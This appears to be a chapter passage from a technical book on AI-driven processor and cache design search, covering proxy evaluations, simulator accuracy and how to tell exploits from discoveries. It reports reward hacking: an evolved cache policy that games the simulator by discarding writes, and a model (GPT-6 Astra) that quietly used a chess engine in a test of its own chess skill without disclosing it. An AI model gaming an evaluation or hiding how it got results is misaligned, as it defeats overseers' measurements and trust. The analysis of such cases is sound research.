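Under the chapter's rule, a team may use a quick estimate to choose which designs to test, but never to finally reject one. That works for three designs, but with 10,000 the team has to reject nearly all of them based on the estimate and can check only a sample of those it rejected.

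This problem arose in ArchAgent, where a full-length simulation could take 12 times as long as a short one. Testing ten policies at full length could therefore use as much machine time as about 120 short evaluations. Gupta and colleagues couldn't skip the long runs, because they report that some results on short runs did not carry over to long ones. They don't give the average loss for random policies and for winning ones, which a calibration check would require.

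The long runs also took more time than the plan suggests. Four-core simulations often took two to four days, and ChampSim cannot save its progress, so a run interrupted by machine maintenance had to start over. A reference budget should allow for lost runs.

A search can find better policies with shorter evaluations, even though they are less accurate. Policy62, ArchAgent's best policy on Google's workloads, came from a two-day search with runs of 20 million instructions, and it beat LRU by 8.2 per cent with prefetching on. A four-day search with runs of 50 million instructions produced a policy that beat LRU by 5.4 per cent under the same condition. The shorter runs may have helped by letting the search try more policies per day, but with only one search of each kind, the difference could be luck.

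A team limited to 20 reference runs could reasonably use one on the existing design, twelve on finalists from different families, and five on random candidates. It could then use the last two to compare the winner with the existing design on fresh programs. Five random candidates are too few to estimate a slope, but they will usually reveal a proxy that is badly wrong everywhere.

### Making references cheaper

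The other way to fit more reference runs into the available computing time is to make each run faster. *BOOMerang* (Hermida-Rivera, Toubes and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to make the gem5 simulator imitate BOOM, an open-source processor. The reference was a much slower simulation of the processor's hardware description, as in Cui and colleagues' similar experiment.

Their first attempts overfitted. The agents could see results for 36 small test programs, and the researchers kept 42 others hidden. Accuracy on the visible programs improved steadily, but accuracy on the hidden ones soon stopped improving. Agents then wrote 50 more programs designed to expose mismatches, which didn't help. Hidden accuracy improved only after the researchers gave the agents 22 longer and more varied programs that resembled the hidden ones. By then the hidden results had influenced how the researchers designed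 the process, so the hidden programs were no longer an independent test. The researchers added a second hidden set of 130 recordings from the SPEC 2017 suite.

Rerunning the finished process from the start took less than two days and cost about $1,560 in model fees. The average error in instructions per cycle was 2.8 per cent over all the programs and 3.6 per cent on the 130 hidden recordings. However, the hardware simulation assumed an idealised, very fast main memory, so this version of gem5 would be a poor reference for cache policies, whose main benefit is avoiding slow memory.

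A simulator calibrated to match an existing processor may still fail on a changed one, which is a problem for search because search works by changing the design. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues found that adding a new feature to both gem5 and BOOM could expose mismatches that were already there.

Their second process went in the opposite direction, from simulator to hardware. Agents proposed 74 features for the processor, and 73 of them improved its performance in gem5. Other agents then tried to write these features into BOOM's hardware description and succeeded with 72. On the test programs used for the translation, the hardware results were within about 1.5 per cent of gem5's on average, which is a very good prediction by the usual standard.

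But only 20 of the 72 features made the processor faster. A processor's speed is its instructions per cycle multiplied by its clock frequency, and the clock can run no faster than the *critical path* allows, which is the slowest chain of logic that has to finish within one cycle. So

new speed / old speed = (1 + gain in instructions per cycle) / (1 + increase in critical path).

One feature raised instructions per cycle by 0.08 per cent but lengthened the critical path by 244 per cent, which would cut the speed to about 29 per cent of its original value. The simulator did not show this slowdown because it counts cycles and treats cycle length as fixed.

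Some of the failures were repairable. One feature raised instructions per cycle by 34 per cent but depended on a long path from the second-level cache. An agent shortened the path by adding a cycle of delay, which lowered instructions per cycle by only 0.7 per cent. Another feature gave a 2.5 per cent gain in the hardware version, but the same kind of repair caused a 7.7 per cent loss, which outweighed the gain. Combining eight of the best features raised instructions per cycle by 28.9 per cent and lengthened the critical path by 3 per cent, for a net gain of 25 per cent.

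Each translation cost about $110 in model fees. The whole project also used about 330,000 processor-hours, or about 4,500 per feature, and nearly 10,000 hours on *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be rewired by software. That is too much for every candidate in a search, but an industrial team could do it for ten finalists. The timing results are also not final, because the critical paths come from synthesis in an old 130-nanometre technology, before anyone routes the wires.

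Sankaralingam describes a faster method, in which a language model writes a small simulator for each new mechanism. Anthropic's Claude did this for eight cache policies in hours. If the same model proposes the mechanism and writes its simulator, however, a misunderstanding about the hardware can end up in both. Such a simulator is better for discarding weak ideas than for confirming that the best one works.

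### How close to hardware is close enough

Gupta and colleagues concluded from Policy12 that searches need simulators that are better verified or closer to the hardware design. Sankaralingam thinks conventional digital logic often does not need checks beyond detailed simulation. They disagree less than this suggests, because he accepts that a search will optimise the wrong thing if its evaluation is inaccurate, and he relies on FPGA prototypes to catch faults before manufacture. Gupta and colleagues also complain that simulation is already too slow for the search they want to run.

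His other safeguards are measurements from deployed chips, several objectives at once, varied workloads and generous targets. He argues that a team aiming to double performance has still succeeded if it reaches 1.5 times the original. Generous targets work well against ordinary inaccuracy, because a simulator error of 13 per cent matters little when the goal is to double performance. The same error could easily account for all of Policy31's 0.9 per cent gain.

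The safeguards are weaker against a loophole. Sankaralingam expects a design that games one objective to usually do worse on others. But Policy12 would probably have done well on most of them, on any workload that writes data, because a cache that throws writes away is faster and uses less memory bandwidth and energy. Measurements from deployed chips would expose the fault only after somebody had manufactured the design, and he acknowledges that a first generation of designs has no such measurements to learn from.

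The BOOM results are the best evidence so far on whether detailed simulation is sufficient, and they suggest it isn't. BOOM is conventional digital logic, and gem5 predicted its cycle counts closely, yet 52 of 72 apparent improvements didn't make the processor faster as first translated. The results cover only one processor and one technology, and better engineering would turn some of the 52 into real improvements. Still, anyone who claims that a new processor feature makes programs run faster should synthesise it first. Simulation is enough for a claim about cycle counts, as long as the simulator enforces its own rules.

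### Telling an exploit from a discovery

Even if a reference confirms that a strange design works, the design may still be undesirable. Krakovna and colleagues knew of no objective way to separate exploits from discoveries. A workable way is for the team to fix its claim in advance, then check whether the gain survives under every condition the claim covers.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on an FPGA. Each candidate ran on the chip itself, so the search had no simulator to exploit. The task was to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one using at most 100 logic cells and no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the circuit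 distinguished the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

Only 32 cells contributed to the circuit's performance. Several of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them at a fixed value made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers normally treat such effects as faults to avoid.

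For Thompson it was a discovery, because he had set out to let evolution use whatever the silicon could do. A manufacturer would need the circuit to work on every chip of that model, in a cold car as well as a warm laboratory. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* notes that chips of the same model differ physically, so a circuit evolved in this way could end up working on only one of them. The evaluation was as faithful as possible to one chip but provided no evidence about any other. Testing each candidate on five chips at different temperatures would have helped show whether it worked more widely, and would probably have produced a different circuit.

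Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. Dharna and colleagues describe search programs that proposed quantum optics experiments, which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. When AlphaGo made its famous move in 2016, some Go players thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Reviewers who were free to reject designs for looking absurd would have rejected these. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both discoveries and exploits, and that rigorous verification is needed to tell them apart.

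Sometimes the claim itself is unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The model's instructions said that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final message.

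Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out from its own knowledge and reasoning, without mentioning engines. In five games the model read the definition, didn't use an engine and lost. Hoang also tried 41 other wordings three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten, and three short definitions reduced it to none in ten.

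The samples are small, and a model that used the engine in up to about 45 per cent of games could plausibly show no use in five. But the fall from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be luck. It suggests that in the original test the model often treated the engine as part of its ability, although Hoang agrees that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves. Brendan Long objected in a reply that finding the right wording afterwards is little help to someone who has to know beforehand that a system will do what they mean.

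Whether the model cheated and whether the result is valid are separate questions. NIST argues that a measurement's validity depends on what the evaluator intended, not on what the model intended. The 19 wins are therefore not a valid measure of the model's own chess skill, though they would be good results if the owner had only wanted games won. *CheatBench* (2026) includes similar chess and Go tasks and counts any attempt to get outside engine help as cheating, although its instructions don't explicitly forbid it. This is a sound way to exclude invalid results, but a weaker basis for saying that a model knowingly broke a rule.

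### Good designs that fail the check

A strict procedure can also reject real improvements. How strict it should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that a design meets the claim, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × the cost of a false acceptance, and rejecting it has an expected loss of p × the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is the better choice when

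p > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection).

If a faulty chip costs $10 million to redesign and missing a good idea costs $1 million, the team should be at least 91 per cent sure of a design before accepting it. For a software change that engineers can undo in minutes, a false acceptance might cost $1,000 and a missed improvement $9,000, so 10 per cent is enough. In the worked example, an untested finalist has about a 30 per cent chance of clearing the 2-point threshold. That would be enough to try the software change straight away, but the chip would need a reference evaluation first.

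False rejections are harder to notice because nobody runs the reference on a design that the proxy has discarded. In the example, each of the ten designs with the largest real gains has about a 4 per cent chance of being a finalist, so the ten finalists probably include none of them. Testing the top 100 would raise each one's chance to about 18 per cent. The random candidates in a calibration check give some idea of what the proxy is missing, and testing a few designs from just below the cut-off would give a better one.

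Hermida-Rivera and colleagues built an exception into their process because a correct new feature could lower a design's score by exposing an old mismatch between gem5 and the hardware description. An agent that suspected this could mark the design, and the next round would continue from it despite its score. Agents used the exception 11 times in 195 rounds. The final design still had to meet the original accuracy target, so a mistaken exception would waste computing time but would not let a bad translation through.

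*Running the Lighthouse Loop* recommends recording each rejected design with the reason and the evaluation at which it failed. If engineers later correct an error that caused rejections, they can find the affected designs and test them again.
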